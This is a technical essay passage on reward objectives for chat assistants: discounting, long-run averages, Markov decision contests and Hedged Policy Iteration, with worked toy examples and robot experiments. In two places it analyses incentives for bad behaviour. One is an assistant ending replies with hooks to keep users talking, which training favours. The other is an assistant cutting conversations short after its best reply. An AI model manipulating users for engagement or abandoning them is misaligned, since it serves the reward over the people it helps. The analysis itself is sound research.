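The average length is 10.6 turns, which corresponds to γ = 0.906. That value predicts that 9 per cent of users leave after the first turn, but the true figure is more than four times as high. After five turns, the predicted number of departures is almost twice the actual number.

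This affects when the assistant should ask. Postponing the question by one turn gains 1 now and loses 1.5 on the next turn if the user is still there. Waiting is better when the chance of leaving is above one third. In this mixture, the assistant should answer the first message and ask at the second turn, for an average total of 14.6. With the single γ of 0.906, it would ask at once and average 14.4. The loss is small here because the patient users contribute most of the total. In WildChat, the average of 2.5 turns corresponds to γ = 0.6. Because this is below 2/3, an assistant planning with it would never ask, even though a question at the second turn is worthwhile.

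*Online Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Episode Lengths* (Mandal and Radanović, 2023) extends the equivalence to this situation. It shows that random lengths from any distribution correspond to some form of discounting, though the discount factor γ may vary from step to step. The weight on a turn is the chance that the conversation reaches it. In the mixture above, the weights begin 1, 0.575, 0.471 and 0.433, falling steeply at first and then slowly. The paper's algorithm can estimate an unknown length distribution as it learns, with similar guarantees on regret.

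Mandal and Radanović use numerical rewards, so someone would still have to combine the idea with human comparisons. They test their algorithms on a grid world. The best policy again depends on the turn number, but this is much easier to know than the time remaining, since the transcript shows how many turns have passed.

### Replies that change when users leave

Even a flexible discount assumes that departures don't depend on what the assistant does. The developer can drop that assumption by using the absorbing state and letting the chance of entering it depend on the conversation and the reply. The weight on a later turn then varies with the policy, because each policy produces its own pattern of departures.

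Suppose 90 per cent of users stay after an answer, but only a fraction q stay after a clarifying question. Always answering is worth 10 and asking first is worth 15q, so the assistant should not ask if questions drive away more than a third of users. With a fixed discount of 0.9, asking first is worth 13.5, so the assistant would ask regardless of how many users leave.

Modelling departures correctly creates another problem, because it rewards an assistant for keeping users in the conversation. Suppose one assistant's replies are worth 1 each and 90 per cent of users stay after every turn. A second assistant's replies are worth only 0.9 each, but they end with a hook that keeps 95 per cent of users. The expected totals are 10 for the first and 18 for the second, so training favours the hook. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the totals are 10 and 9, so training favours the better replies. The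 fixed discount misrepresents how long users stay, but it doesn't reward the assistant for keeping them.

That protection works only if the replies don't affect when the training conversations end, which a developer can arrange with simulated users. Real users leave for their own reasons, and if the software counts everything after they leave as zero, training again rewards the model for delaying their departure.

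A discount also gives the most weight to the earliest turns. At γ = 0.9, the first ten turns carry 65 per cent of the total weight, which suits a short chat better than an assistant that someone uses for years. Raising γ spreads the weight more evenly, but judges then have longer runs to read. Colaço Carr and colleagues consider both discounted and average objectives useful. Their joint paper uses the long-run average, which weights all turns equally, and Colaço Carr works out a discounted version of their pairwise model elsewhere.

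## Judging policies by their long-run average

Colaço Carr and colleagues apply the long-run average to pairwise preferences in the *Markov decision contest*, a model they presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Their judge compares single turns instead of whole conversations. A policy solves the contest if the judge prefers no other policy to it on average over the long run.

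The toy problem needs one change to illustrate this. In the original version, one question makes the user's wishes clear forever, so the turn spent asking it does not lower the long-run average. Suppose instead that after each informed answer there is a 0.1 chance that the user changes the subject and their wishes become unclear again.

| What the user wants | Action | Worth | Next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
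| Unclear | Answer | 1 | Unclear |
| Unclear | Ask | 0 | Clear |
| Clear | Answer | 1.5 | Clear (0.9) or unclear (0.1) |

An assistant that asks whenever the user's wishes are unclear follows each question with an average of ten informed answers. It earns 15 over 11 turns, or 1.36 per turn, while an assistant that never asks earns 1 per turn. If the chance of a new subject were δ instead of 0.1, asking would average 1.5/(1 + δ) per turn, so it is worthwhile if δ is below one half. The decision now depends on how quickly the user's answer goes out of date, not on the number of turns left.

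Temporary behavior also doesn't affect the long-run average. An assistant that gives plain answers for its first thousand turns before it starts asking has the same long-run average, 1.36, as one that asks from the start. Wei, Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation*, count this as an advantage for systems that run more or less forever, such as servers.

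### Describing a policy by its shares of time

A policy's *occupancy measure* x gives the long-run share of turns that it spends in each state-action pair:

x(s, a) = limit, as T grows, of (1/T) × [the sum over the first T turns of the probability of being in state s and taking action a]

The toy problem has three such pairs: the plain answer, the question and the informed answer. For the assistant that always asks, their shares are 0, 1/11 and 10/11. Multiplying each share by the turn's reward and adding the results gives an average reward of 1.36.

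For some policies, the limit does not exist. An assistant might ask when necessary for 10 turns, never ask for the next 100, ask when necessary again for the next 1,000, and so on, with each block ten times as long as the last. Its share of informed answers so far would swing between about 8 and 83 per cent forever. A stationary policy can't do this if the environment meets the condition described below, but a history-dependent one can. Colaço Carr and colleagues compare only policies whose shares converge.

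Many combinations of shares are impossible. An assistant can't give only informed answers, for example, because it has to ask again whenever the subject changes. The *flow equations* express such limits. For every state s′,

sum over a′ of x(s′, a′) = sum over s and a of x(s, a) P(s′ | s, a)

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows action a in state s. The left side is the share of turns spent in s′, and the right side is the share of turns that lead into s′. Over any stretch of a run, the number of turns in a state and the number of moves into it can differ by at most one, because of the first and last turns. Dividing by the length of the run makes that difference vanish. The argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so the equations also hold for policies that use the whole history.

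In the toy problem, both flow equations reduce to one condition, that the share of questions is a tenth of the share of informed answers. Since the three shares add up to 1, the possible combinations form a line. At one end is the assistant that never asks, and at the other is the one that always asks. A stationary policy that asks with probability p at each unclear turn lies somewhere between them and earns an average of

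(1 + 14p)/(1 + 10p)

At p = 0.1 this is already 1.2, because an assistant that does not ask on one unclear turn can ask on the next.

With more states, the line becomes a polytope, a flat-sided shape in many dimensions. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that each corner corresponds to a deterministic policy and moving along an edge from one corner to the next changes the action in only one state.

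### Conditions on the environment

Shares of time describe a policy properly only if they do not depend on where the run started. The *unichain* condition ensures this by requiring every stationary deterministic policy to settle into a single set of recurring states, wherever it starts. The policy may pass through other states first, but it eventually stops returning to them.

The changed toy problem meets this condition. An assistant that never asks may start with a user whose wishes are clear, but the subject eventually changes and the wishes then stay unclear. The original toy problem does not meet the condition, because an assistant that never asks gives plain answers forever if it starts with an unclear request and informed answers forever if it starts with a clear one.

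Colaço Carr and colleagues mention a simple repair that adds a small chance of returning to the start from every state. But if that chance is the same everywhere, the repair brings back discounting. With a 1 per cent chance of restarting on every turn, an assistant that asks whenever necessary in the original toy problem averages 1.485, exactly 0.01 times its discounted total at γ = 0.99, because each restart begins a new run of random length.

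Multiplying a discounted total by 1 − γ puts it on the same scale as a long-run average, and the two are close when γ is close to 1. *Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Linear MDPs via Approximation by Discounted-Reward MDPs* (Hong, Chae and colleagues, 2024) uses this to solve average-reward problems with discounted methods. In the changed toy problem, the best policy's scaled total, starting from an unclear request, is 1.24 at γ = 0.9 and 1.35 at γ = 0.99, compared with a true average of 1.36.

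A developer may not be able to tell whether a large problem is unichain, because the definition covers every deterministic policy and there can be far too many to check one by one. Tsitsiklis, in *NP-Hardness of checking the unichain condition in average cost MDPs*, proves that detecting a violation is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases. *On polynomial cases of the unichain classification problem for Markov Decision Processes* (2008) gives fast methods for problems in which some state keeps recurring under every deterministic policy, or in which some action can keep the process in one state forever. The unclear state in the changed toy problem has both properties.

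Work on ordinary rewards often makes weaker assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume only that an equation for the best achievable average has a solution, with the same average for every starting state. The original toy problem satisfies this, since the best average is 1.5 from either state. But a single best behaviour is enough for a reward problem, while a contest with circular preferences may require a policy that can mix several behaviours in exact proportions.

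A second condition, *aperiodicity*, rules out policies that visit states in a fixed cycle. If users changed the subject after every informed answer, an assistant that always asks would alternate between questions and informed answers. It would spend half its turns in each state, but its probability of being in a given state on a given turn would never converge. The definition of a solution doesn't need this condition, but the iterative algorithm described below does.

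### Comparing one turn with another

A contest consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, a starting distribution and a preference margin M(z, z′), where z and z′ are state-action pairs. To compare policy π with policy π′, one averages the margin over their shares of time:

M̄(π, π′) = sum over all z and z′ of x(z) x′(z′) M(z, z′)

Here x and x′ are the occupancy measures of π and π′. In effect, the judge compares a random turn from the long run of each policy and gives a margin between the two. Policy π solves the contest if M̄(π, π′) is at least zero for every π′, including every history-dependent policy whose shares converge.

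In the toy problem, let the margin be the difference in what two turns are worth. An assistant that always asks spends 1/11 of its turns on questions, which lose to a plain answer by 1, and 10/11 on informed answers, which beat it by 0.5. Its average margin over the assistant that never asks is

(1/11) × (−1) + (10/11) × 0.5 = 0.364

This equals the difference between their average rewards, as it does in any reward problem. If M(z, z′) = r(z) − r(z′), the double sum splits into the average reward of π minus that of π′, because each policy's shares add up to 1. No rival is then ahead of π if and only if π has the highest possible average reward. Every average-reward problem is therefore a contest, but no reward function can reproduce a contest with circular margins.

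The average margin cannot exceed the largest single margin, so it stays bounded even in endless conversations, where totals grow without limit. Each run also contributes shares instead of a total, so the judge never has to compare runs of unequal length.

A developer who fits M to people's choices must still decide what M measures. If M is based on choice probabilities, the solution can differ from the one that maximises reward, as it did for single replies. Suppose that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the chance of a new subject in the toy problem is 0.52. Asking then gives an average reward of 0.987, slightly less than the 1 from never asking. But if M is the choice probability minus one half, an informed answer beats a plain one by 0.122 and a question loses to a plain one by 0.231. With these margins, the assistant that asks is preferred to the one that never asks whenever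 the chance of a new subject is below 0.53. This is because converting rewards to probabilities shrinks the large loss from a question more than the small gain from an informed answer.

Circular margins between turns don't always lead to circular preferences between policies. Suppose the judge prefers a question to an informed answer, but still prefers an informed answer to a plain one and a plain answer to a question, which completes a circle. The calculation that gave 0.364 doesn't depend on the margin between a question and an informed answer, so the assistant that always asks still wins. A circle needs at least three strategies, and here there are only two pure strategies to compare, because the flow equations fix the ratio of questions to informed answers.

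### Why a stationary policy is enough

The first main result is that every finite unichain contest has a stationary solution, even though the definition of a solution compares it with history-dependent policies. This holds because a policy's score depends only on its occupancy measure, and stationary policies can produce every occupancy measure that any policy can.

Take any history-dependent policy whose shares x settle. Those shares satisfy the flow equations. Now define a stationary policy that, in each state, takes each action as often as the original policy did over the long run:

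d(a | s) = x(s, a)/x(s)

where x(s) is the total share of time in state s. In states that the original policy almost never visits, the choice doesn't matter. If the new policy starts with the state shares x(s), the flow equations keep those shares the same from one turn to the next. A unichain environment has only one set of state shares with this property for each stationary policy, so the new policy ends up with them wherever it starts. Its occupancy measure is therefore x.

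For example, suppose an assistant in the toy problem tosses a coin at the start and then either always asks or never asks. This policy requires the assistant to remember the toss. Its expected shares are 1/2 for plain answers, 1/22 for questions and 10/22 for informed answers. At unclear turns it asks 1/22 ÷ (1/2 + 1/22) = 1/12 of the time. A stationary assistant that asks with probability 1/12 at every unclear turn has the same shares, so any rival does equally well against either assistant.

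Colaço Carr and colleagues take this equivalence from a textbook by Martin Puterman. The textbook's version, like the one Luo and Pappas state, also covers policies whose shares never settle. Any values that such shares keep returning to also satisfy the flow equations, so a stationary policy can match each of them.

A solution exists. The possible occupancy measures form a closed, convex set, so any weighted average of two of them is also possible. In a two-player game on such a set, with a payoff that is linear in each player's choice, some choice has the best worst-case payoff. Both players here have the same options, and swapping their choices flips the sign of the payoff, so the best worst-case payoff is zero. A policy that achieves it never loses on average to any rival.

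The solution may have to randomise. Suppose the assistant can write informed answers in three styles, and the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A by equal margins. The solution is then to ask at every unclear turn and use each style for a third of the informed answers. In an average-reward problem, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

This argument fails without the unichain condition. Suppose an assistant starts with general answers and can switch at any turn, permanently, to answers tailored to the user's expertise or to the user's goals. The judge prefers general answers to expertise answers, expertise answers to goal answers, and goal answers to general answers, each by a margin of 0.5. A history-dependent assistant can pick one of the three at random at the start, keep to it, and tie with every rival. A stationary assistant either never switches or has the same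 nonzero chance of switching on every turn, in which case it eventually switches, so it can't stay with general answers with probability one third. Its smallest optimality gap is 1/6, which it reaches by switching to expertise answers with probability two thirds and to goal answers otherwise.

The result also depends on whether the judge compares single turns or whole trajectories. A margin between single turns can't include the penalty for inconsistency from the earlier example with two replies and three styles, unless the state records the style of earlier replies. So the theorem doesn't justify the memoryless policies that Swamy and colleagues use in SPO for comparisons of whole trajectories.

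### Solving a contest exactly

A direct way to solve the game would be to list every deterministic policy, compute the margin between each pair, and find the best mixture. With 4 actions, there are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, deterministic policies for 10 states and about a trillion for 20 states.

Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the list by searching over shares of time. They use a *linear program*, which is a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Standard software solves such problems in a time that grows only polynomially with their size. The difficulty is that the developer wants the best worst case, which involves a maximum over the policy and a minimum over its rivals. The theory of duality for linear programs turns the inner minimum into a maximum, so that one program can handle both:

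maximise κ over x, h and κ, subject to

1. [sum over z of x(z) M(z, (s, a))] + E[h(next state)] − h(s) ≥ κ, for every state s and action a
2. the flow equations for x
3. shares x that are at least zero and add up to 1

The number κ is a lead the policy is guaranteed to have over every rival. The first constraint covers each turn a rival could take, and its first term is the policy's average margin over that turn. A rival can't choose its turns freely, since a good turn may be available only after a bad one. The numbers h, one for each state, account for this restriction.

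If we weight each of the first constraints by the rival's share of that turn and add them up, the h terms cancel, because over the long run the rival enters each state as often as it leaves it. This leaves M̄(π, π′) ≥ κ for any rival. By duality, κ equals the true worst case for the right h, so the best κ is zero.

Here is the check for the assistant that always asks in the toy problem, with h set to 0 in the unclear state and −1.364 in the clear state.

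| The rival's turn | Average margin over it | Expected change in h | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.364 | 0 | 0.364 |
| Question | 1.364 | −1.364 | 0 |
| Informed answer | −0.136 | 0.136 | 0 |

In the last row, the assistant is slightly behind whenever the rival gives an informed answer. But a rival has to ask one question for every ten informed answers, and it loses 1.364 on the question. The change in h spreads this loss over the ten answers that follow. No sum is negative, so no rival can be ahead on average, and any rival that keeps giving plain answers falls behind.

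For 10 states and 4 actions, the program has 51 variables (40 shares, 10 values of h, and κ) and 91 constraints. Of the constraints, 40 concern the rival's turns, 10 are flow equations, 40 keep the shares nonnegative, and one makes them add up to 1. The corresponding program for an ordinary reward has 40 variables and 51 constraints. Circular preferences therefore make the problem somewhat larger but keep it in the same complexity class, a result that Colaço Carr and colleagues call surprising.

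The program needs exact inputs, however. With 40 state-action pairs, the developer has to know 780 separate margins and every transition probability. The guarantee of polynomial time covers only unichain contests, and Tsitsiklis showed that checking whether a contest is unichain can be harder than solving the program. The program also has variables for every state, so it can't be used for large problems.

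### Hedged Policy Iteration

For larger problems, Colaço Carr and colleagues propose an algorithm that improves a policy step by step. A standard game-solving method would need to store and update a probability for each deterministic policy. Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) only stores action probabilities for each state. It starts by giving every action the same probability and then repeats four steps:

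1. It computes the occupancy measure x of the current policy and adds it to a running average x̄ over all rounds.
2. For each state-action pair z, it computes the *cumulant*, c(z) = sum over z′ of x(z′) M(z, z′). This is the expected margin of z over a random turn by the current policy.
3. It computes Q(s, a), the sum of all the cumulants that the policy can expect after taking action a in state s and then continuing as usual.
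4. It updates the action probabilities in every state by the rule d_new(a | s) ∝ d(a | s) exp(ηQ(s, a)), where η is the step size.

The cumulant replaces the reward, but it changes from round to round because it measures each turn against the current policy. Its average over the policy's own turns is always zero, since a policy ties with itself. This is why the endless sum in step 3 can have a finite value. As the process settles into its usual shares, the expected cumulant approaches zero, so the sum captures only the temporary advantage or disadvantage of the starting point. Colaço Carr and colleagues call Q(s, a) a *marginal value* and write V(s) for the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the policy takes in s. The algorithm needs aperiodicity here because in a periodic environment the expected cumulant could alternate forever, and the sum might not settle.

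In the first round of the toy problem, the assistant asks at half of the unclear turns and has an average reward of 1.333. The cumulants are therefore −0.333 for a plain answer, −1.333 for a question and 0.167 for an informed answer. A question's cumulant is 1 lower than a plain answer's, but a question leads to the clear state, where the policy gives an average of ten informed answers, each with a reward 0.167 above average. That adds 1.667, so Q is 0.667 higher for asking than for answering. With η = 0.3, the update raises the chance of asking from 50 to 55 per cent.

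The algorithm does not return the policy from its last round. The update in step 4 is the Hedge algorithm, which Freund and Schapire introduced in 1995, and with circular preferences its latest choice may keep cycling. HPI instead returns the stationary policy whose occupancy measure equals the running average x̄, using the same formula as before:

d(a | s) = x̄(s, a)/x̄(s)

Averaging the shares gives a different policy from averaging the action probabilities. If one round produced the assistant that always asks and another the assistant that never asks, averaging their action probabilities would give a policy that asks at half of unclear turns, whereas averaging their shares gives one that asks at 1/12 of them, as in the coin example. This is because the assistant that never asks spends all its time in the unclear state, so it contributes eleven times as many unclear turns to the average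 as the other assistant. Luo and Pappas give a general formula for this weighting when two deterministic policies differ in one state. HPI returns a policy with the same long-run shares as a random draw from its past policies, without having to store the draw. SPO's theoretical version uses such a random draw.

### How many rounds the guarantee requires

After K rounds with a suitable step size, the returned policy's optimality gap is at most

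4 M_max τ √(log|A|/K)

where M_max is the largest possible margin, |A| is the number of actions, and τ measures how long the effects of a starting state can last. The proof has three parts.

The first is an identity for the average margin of any rival π′ over the current policy π:

M̄(π′, π) = sum over s and a of x′(s, a) [Q(s, a) − V(s)]

A competing policy's long-run average exceeds the original policy's by the sum of its advantages in each state, weighted by how often it visits that state. This follows from the flow equations, because the value the competing policy gains by entering states cancels the value it loses by leaving them.

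The second part is Hedge's own guarantee. In each state, no fixed set of action probabilities would have scored more in total than the ones HPI used by more than

log|A|/η + ηK(2M_max τ)²

because no value of Q is larger than 2M_max τ in size. A small η makes the first term large, as the policy then learns slowly. A large η makes the second term large, as the policy then overreacts to each round. The best compromise makes the terms equal, and dividing their sum by K gives the bound above.

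The bound holds in every state, so it also holds for any rival's weighted average over states. Because the average margin is linear in the shares, a rival's lead over the returned policy equals its average lead over the policies from all K rounds.

With M_max = 1, τ = 10 and four actions, a gap of at most 0.1 requires about 222,000 rounds. Halving the target gap or doubling τ multiplies this by four. The number of actions matters much less because the number of rounds grows only with its logarithm. If an action were a reply of 300 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, the number of possible replies would have 1,501 digits, but the number of rounds would rise only about 2,500-fold.

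The number of states does not appear in the bound because each state runs its own copy of Hedge. Even-dar, Kakade and Mansour (2004) had already used a separate learner in each state in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*, which studied rewards that can change at every step. Their bound also depends on the logarithm of the number of actions and not on the number of states. According to *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (2019), the regret of the 2004 method over T steps grows as τ²√(T ln|A|), where τ limits how long the process takes to settle. HPI's bound grows only in proportion to its own τ, but the two are hard to compare because a step in the earlier work is a single action, whereas a round of HPI requires the exact occupancy measure and marginal values of a whole policy.

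For every stationary policy and starting state, τ is an upper bound on a total calculated in two steps. The first step takes each state and adds up, over all later turns, the difference between the chance of being in that state and its long-run share. The second step adds the absolute values of these sums across all states. Colaço Carr and colleagues point out that τ can hide an effect of the number of states, because a process with many states may take longer to settle.

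In the toy problem, the largest result comes from an assistant that never asks but starts with a user whose wishes are clear. It spends ten turns on average in the clear state, although its long-run share of clear turns is zero. Compared with the long-run average, that is ten extra turns in the clear state and ten fewer in the other, so τ is 20. If users changed the subject only once in 100 turns, τ would be 200 and the guarantee would require 100 times as many rounds. Long-lasting effects therefore still increase the number of rounds required, even without a horizon. In the bound, τ plays much the same role that H played before, but it depends on how long an action's consequences can last rather than on when the conversation stops.

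The bound is very loose in this example. For M_max = 1.5, τ = 20 and two actions, it requires about a million rounds to guarantee a gap of 0.1. The first-round policy, which asks half the time, already has a gap of 0.03. With η = 0.3, the gap of the returned policy falls to about 0.002 after 100 rounds.

### Replacing exact calculations with samples

In a large problem, a developer can't compute shares or marginal values for every state, and the policy is a neural network instead of a table. Colaço Carr and colleagues therefore rewrite each step to need only samples. The software runs the current policy for a while and stores the turns. The cumulant of a turn becomes its average margin over the other stored turns. Like a reward, the cumulant is a single number per turn, so any standard method for estimating values can estimate Q.

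Two optimisation problems replace the formulas for the action probabilities. One raises the probability of actions with a high Q while penalising large changes to the policy. The other produces the final policy by training it to imitate turns sampled from all rounds:

maximise over d the sum over s and a of x̄(s, a) log d(a | s)

Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the exact solution to this second problem has the averaged shares x̄. They also prove that the rewritten algorithm keeps the same guarantee when the shares and values are exact. The guarantee does not cover errors from sampling and neural networks.

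A variant called HPI-Clip limits the size of each update in the same way as PPO. If the margin is a difference in rewards, HPI-Clip has the same update objective as PPO, so it generalises the method that OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Both versions of HPI score every turn separately, whereas SPO relies on a judgement of the complete run. Scoring a new turn requires comparing it with many stored ones, so in practice a preference model has to make the comparisons instead of a person.

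## How the long-run average has been tested, and whether it fits conversations

Colaço Carr and colleagues tested Hedged Policy Iteration (HPI) on simulated robots, without a language model or a human judge. In a lay summary, they still conclude that training directly on preferences is more feasible than previously thought, "even for long-horizon tasks like conversational AI assistants". Whether the robot results extend to conversations depends on what the experiments measured and whether a conversation meets the theory's conditions.

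### Thirteen tasks with simulated robots

Colaço Carr and colleagues compared HPI and HPI-Clip with SPO on 13 tasks. A run lasts 2,048 steps by default, though some tasks can end early. They trained each method on each task for a million steps with each of 10 random seeds. They measured the area under the learning curve, so both fast improvement and good final performance raise a method's score.

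Eleven of the tasks come from MuJoCo, a standard benchmark in which simulated bodies walk, swim, reach or balance. Each task already has a reward, and the researchers used the difference in reward between two steps as the preference margin. They then repeated the tests with learned preference models. For each method and task, they saved 500 runs from training with the true margin, drew 100,000 comparisons from those runs, and fitted three preference models to the comparisons.

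In this table, a method counts as better or worse than SPO only if the two 95 per cent confidence intervals don't overlap, which is a strict test.

| Method and source of preferences | Better than SPO | Unclear | Worse than SPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPI-Clip, true margin | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| HPI, true margin | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip, learned model | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| HPI, learned model | 8 | 2 | 1 |

The paper's main text instead puts HPI ahead on 12 of the full 13 tasks, but that figure includes every task where the intervals overlap. The learned models also had an advantage that a developer would lack, because their data came from methods that already had the true margin. They had therefore been exposed to good behaviour before training began.

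The other two tasks have circular preferences. In one, the judge prefers robot arm positions that are further round a circle and, with less weight, further from the centre, so the best policy moves the arm in a full circle. In the other, the judge sorts a walking robot's postures into high, fast and stable. It prefers high to fast, fast to stable, and stable to high, so the best policy spends a third of its time in each.

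Measuring success is harder here because there is no reward to add up. After every 200,000 steps, the researchers trained a new PPO agent to beat the current policy and estimated the optimality gap from its average lead. This estimate is too low if the agent misses the best counter-strategy, so they also checked the robots' movements. As the estimated gap shrank, the arm drew larger circles and the walker divided its time more evenly. HPI and HPI-Clip beat SPO on both tasks, whether the margins were true or learned.

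### What the robots show about long horizons

On the 11 tasks with a reward, HPI-Clip amounts to PPO. The version of SPO in these experiments also runs on PPO, but it replaces each step's score with the average over the whole run. Most of the comparison therefore tests whether a learner does better with a separate score for each step than with one score for the whole run.

Using the average of 2,048 steps should make it harder to measure the effect of a single action, for the same reason that a longer cap made it harder to credit a single reply. If each action affected only its own step and scores varied independently, measuring its effect from the average would take about 2,048 times as many runs as measuring it from that step's score. The practical difference is smaller because real actions have longer effects and PPO's value network removes some of the noise.

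A further experiment supports this explanation. The researchers varied the *comparison horizon*, the number of steps over which they averaged the scores. With a horizon of one step, the method should match HPI-Clip, and with a horizon as long as the full run, it is SPO. In most tasks, performance fell as the horizon grew.

The method of Wu and colleagues also uses a margin at every turn, but it assumes a fixed end. Colaço Carr and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it solves a version of the problem with a penalty for straying from a reference policy. That reason is fair, but without the comparison it is unclear whether HPI's advantage comes from the long-run average or simply from step-level feedback, which a finite-horizon method can also use.

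The software also departed from the theory. HPI's marginal values have no discount, but the implementation used a discount factor of 0.99, so anything that happened 459 or more steps later counted for less than 1 per cent of its full value. On the 11 reward tasks, the implementation returned the latest policy and skipped the averaging step that the guarantee requires. The policy had only about 490 updates, whereas the theoretical bound requires hundreds of thousands of rounds even in small examples. The theorem therefore can't explain HPI's results, which were better than it guarantees.

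Early endings complicate the results too. In the standard versions of these tasks, six of the 11 can stop early, roughly when the robot falls or drops its pole. With true margins, both HPI and HPI-Clip beat SPO on all five tasks that always run to the limit. On the other six, HPI-Clip won two and lost one, and HPI won one and lost one. This may be because a margin cancels any reward a robot earns on every step just for staying up, while the evaluation used total reward per run, which includes that reward. The same problem would affect SPO, leaving neither approach with a clear lead. The pattern is weaker with learned preference models, and with so few tasks it may be due to chance.

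All the methods also learned easy tasks, such as balancing a pole, but then their performance collapsed, because a nearly perfect policy can hardly do better than its own recent versions. The researchers fixed this by also comparing each policy with 100 stored samples from the first, untrained one. I suspect the fix works partly through the constant discussed earlier. Comparisons with a weak policy raise the score of every good step, and a positive score per step rewards the learner for keeping the run going.

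The SPO in these tests is also a new implementation. The original used a different learning algorithm and a learning rate ten times the usual one. When Colaço Carr and colleagues tried raising the learning rate for PPO, it performed worse. They tuned SPO and HPI on the same three tasks and have published their code, so other researchers can check how much these choices matter.

### A transcript never repeats

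The theory describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state. If the state of a chat is the full transcript, that share is zero for every state, because no state occurs twice.

Under the flow equations, the opening message has a share of zero because no transcript leads back to it. Each transcript at the second turn can only follow an opening, so its share is also zero, and the same holds at every later turn. But the shares have to add up to 1, so an endless chat has no occupancy measure, which both the existence proof and the linear program need. It can still have an average reward, such as 1 per turn for an assistant that never asks.

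Nor would the theorem about stationary policies be of much use, since every policy is already stationary when the state is the full transcript.

The natural solution is to use a summary or a window of recent turns as the state. "Clear" and "unclear" in the toy problem are such a summary, and they recur constantly. A window of recent turns can also repeat in principle. But even with only ten possible messages and ten possible replies at each turn, six turns could form a trillion different windows, so a useful state has to group many conversations together.

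But a summary can break the Markov condition, and the guarantee then no longer covers policies that remember what the summary omits. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup studied problems of this kind in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (2023). In their model, the system may see only part of the situation, and the future may depend on the whole past. They give conditions under which an optimal policy exists even when no reward function can express the goal. Those conditions concern how the preferences rank outcomes, so they don't automatically apply to averages of margins.

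### The turns that a long-run average ignores

Even with good summaries, temporary effects don't change the long-run average. In the original toy problem, where the user never changes the subject, asking at turn 1,000 therefore gets the same score as asking at turn 1.

The same is true of an assistant that asks with probability 0.001 at each unclear turn. On average, it gives 999 plain answers before it asks. Over ten turns it earns about 10.01, compared with 13.5 for asking at once, yet both policies count as solutions.

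HPI's update is more sensible than its objective here, because marginal values include temporary losses. For the assistant that asks with probability 0.001, Q is −1.5 for asking and −501.5 for answering, so the update favours asking sooner. But HPI finishes by dividing each action's share by its state's share. The unclear state has a share of zero, so any action satisfies the formula in the one state where the decision matters. The neural-network version would probably still ask, because it learns from stored turns that include early ones.

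An assistant trained to maximize the long-run average could also ask too many questions, because any lasting gain, however small, outweighs any one-off loss. Suppose an assistant opens with 100 questions, each worth 0, instead of answers worth 1, and every later answer improves by 0.01 as a result. The long-run average goes up, but the user would need another 10,000 turns to make up for the 100 lost answers.

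These objections are weaker for an assistant that someone uses for years. If the assistant remembers earlier sessions, the first few turns are a negligible part of the whole interaction. If the user's needs also keep changing, as in the modified toy problem, the assistant faces the same decision repeatedly and the average reflects how well it decides. The long-run average is much less suitable for a chat of two or three turns.

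### A stream of users

As a repair, Colaço Carr and colleagues suggest adding a small chance of restarting from every state. This brings back the random end, so the developer again has to choose an expected conversation length. A 1 per cent chance, for example, implies an average conversation 40 times as long as the average in WildChat.

I think this is still the most convincing way to apply a contest to ordinary chat. The assistant serves one user after another, and each departure leads to the next user's opening message. The chance of leaving can depend on what the assistant writes. Openings recur, so early turns have a positive share. Full transcripts can also recur if conversations have a maximum length. The unichain condition also holds as long as every user eventually leaves.

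The average in this model is the expected total per conversation divided by the expected length. If three quarters of users stay after each turn, asking first earns 4.5 over an average of four turns, or 1.125 per turn, and never asking earns 1 per turn. Keeping users longer does not by itself raise this average. The assistant with hooks in its replies had the higher expected total in the earlier example, but it scores 0.9 per turn, compared with 1 for the assistant with better replies.

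But dividing by length also brings back the incentive to end a conversation after its best reply, even if the user still needs help. A developer with numerical rewards could maximise the total per conversation instead, but pairwise margins provide no total to maximise unless they are differences in reward.

### Discounted contests

Weighting early turns more heavily deals with several of these problems. Colaço Carr (2026) develops the theory of contests further in a McGill University master's thesis, listed as in press in May 2026. The conference paper refers readers to the thesis for a discounted version. A discounted contest replaces the long-run share of a state-action pair with a sum in which each turn's weight is γ times the previous turn's, where γ is less than 1. Multiplying that sum by 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1.

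These shares exist for every policy in every environment, so the definition needs no unichain condition. They also distinguish early questions from late ones. At γ = 0.99 in the original toy problem, an assistant that asks at turn 1 beats one that never asks by an average margin of 0.485, while one that asks at turn 1,000 beats it by about 0.00002.

Discounting also lets stationary policies match policies that use the history, which they could not always do under the long-run average when the unichain condition failed. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove that a memoryless policy can reproduce the occupancy measure of any policy that uses the history. The assistant in the earlier example starts with general answers and can switch permanently to answers about the user's expertise or goals. Under the long-run average, no stationary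 policy could give each of these three kinds of answer a one-third share. At γ = 0.99, a stationary policy that switches with a probability of about 2 per cent per turn, half the time to each alternative, gives each kind exactly one third of the discounted total and ties with every rival.

A problem with a known deadline fits into the same model, again by including the step number in the state and adding a finished state after the last step. Counting from zero, the model weights a comparison between step h of one run and step h′ of another by γ^(h+h′), so dividing the comparison's margin by that amount restores equal weights. Colaço Carr and colleagues note that every finite-horizon contest can be represented this way, which supports their claim that contests cover both finite and infinite horizons.

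The remaining difficulties, such as choosing γ, apply to discounting in general. The robot experiments don't directly evaluate the discounted contest, although their discount factor of 0.99 may make them closer to it than to the long-run average.

### What the judge would have to compare

Preference data for language models mostly compare alternative replies to the same message. A contest also needs margins between replies in different situations. The toy problem showed that the benefit of asking can't be detected without them.

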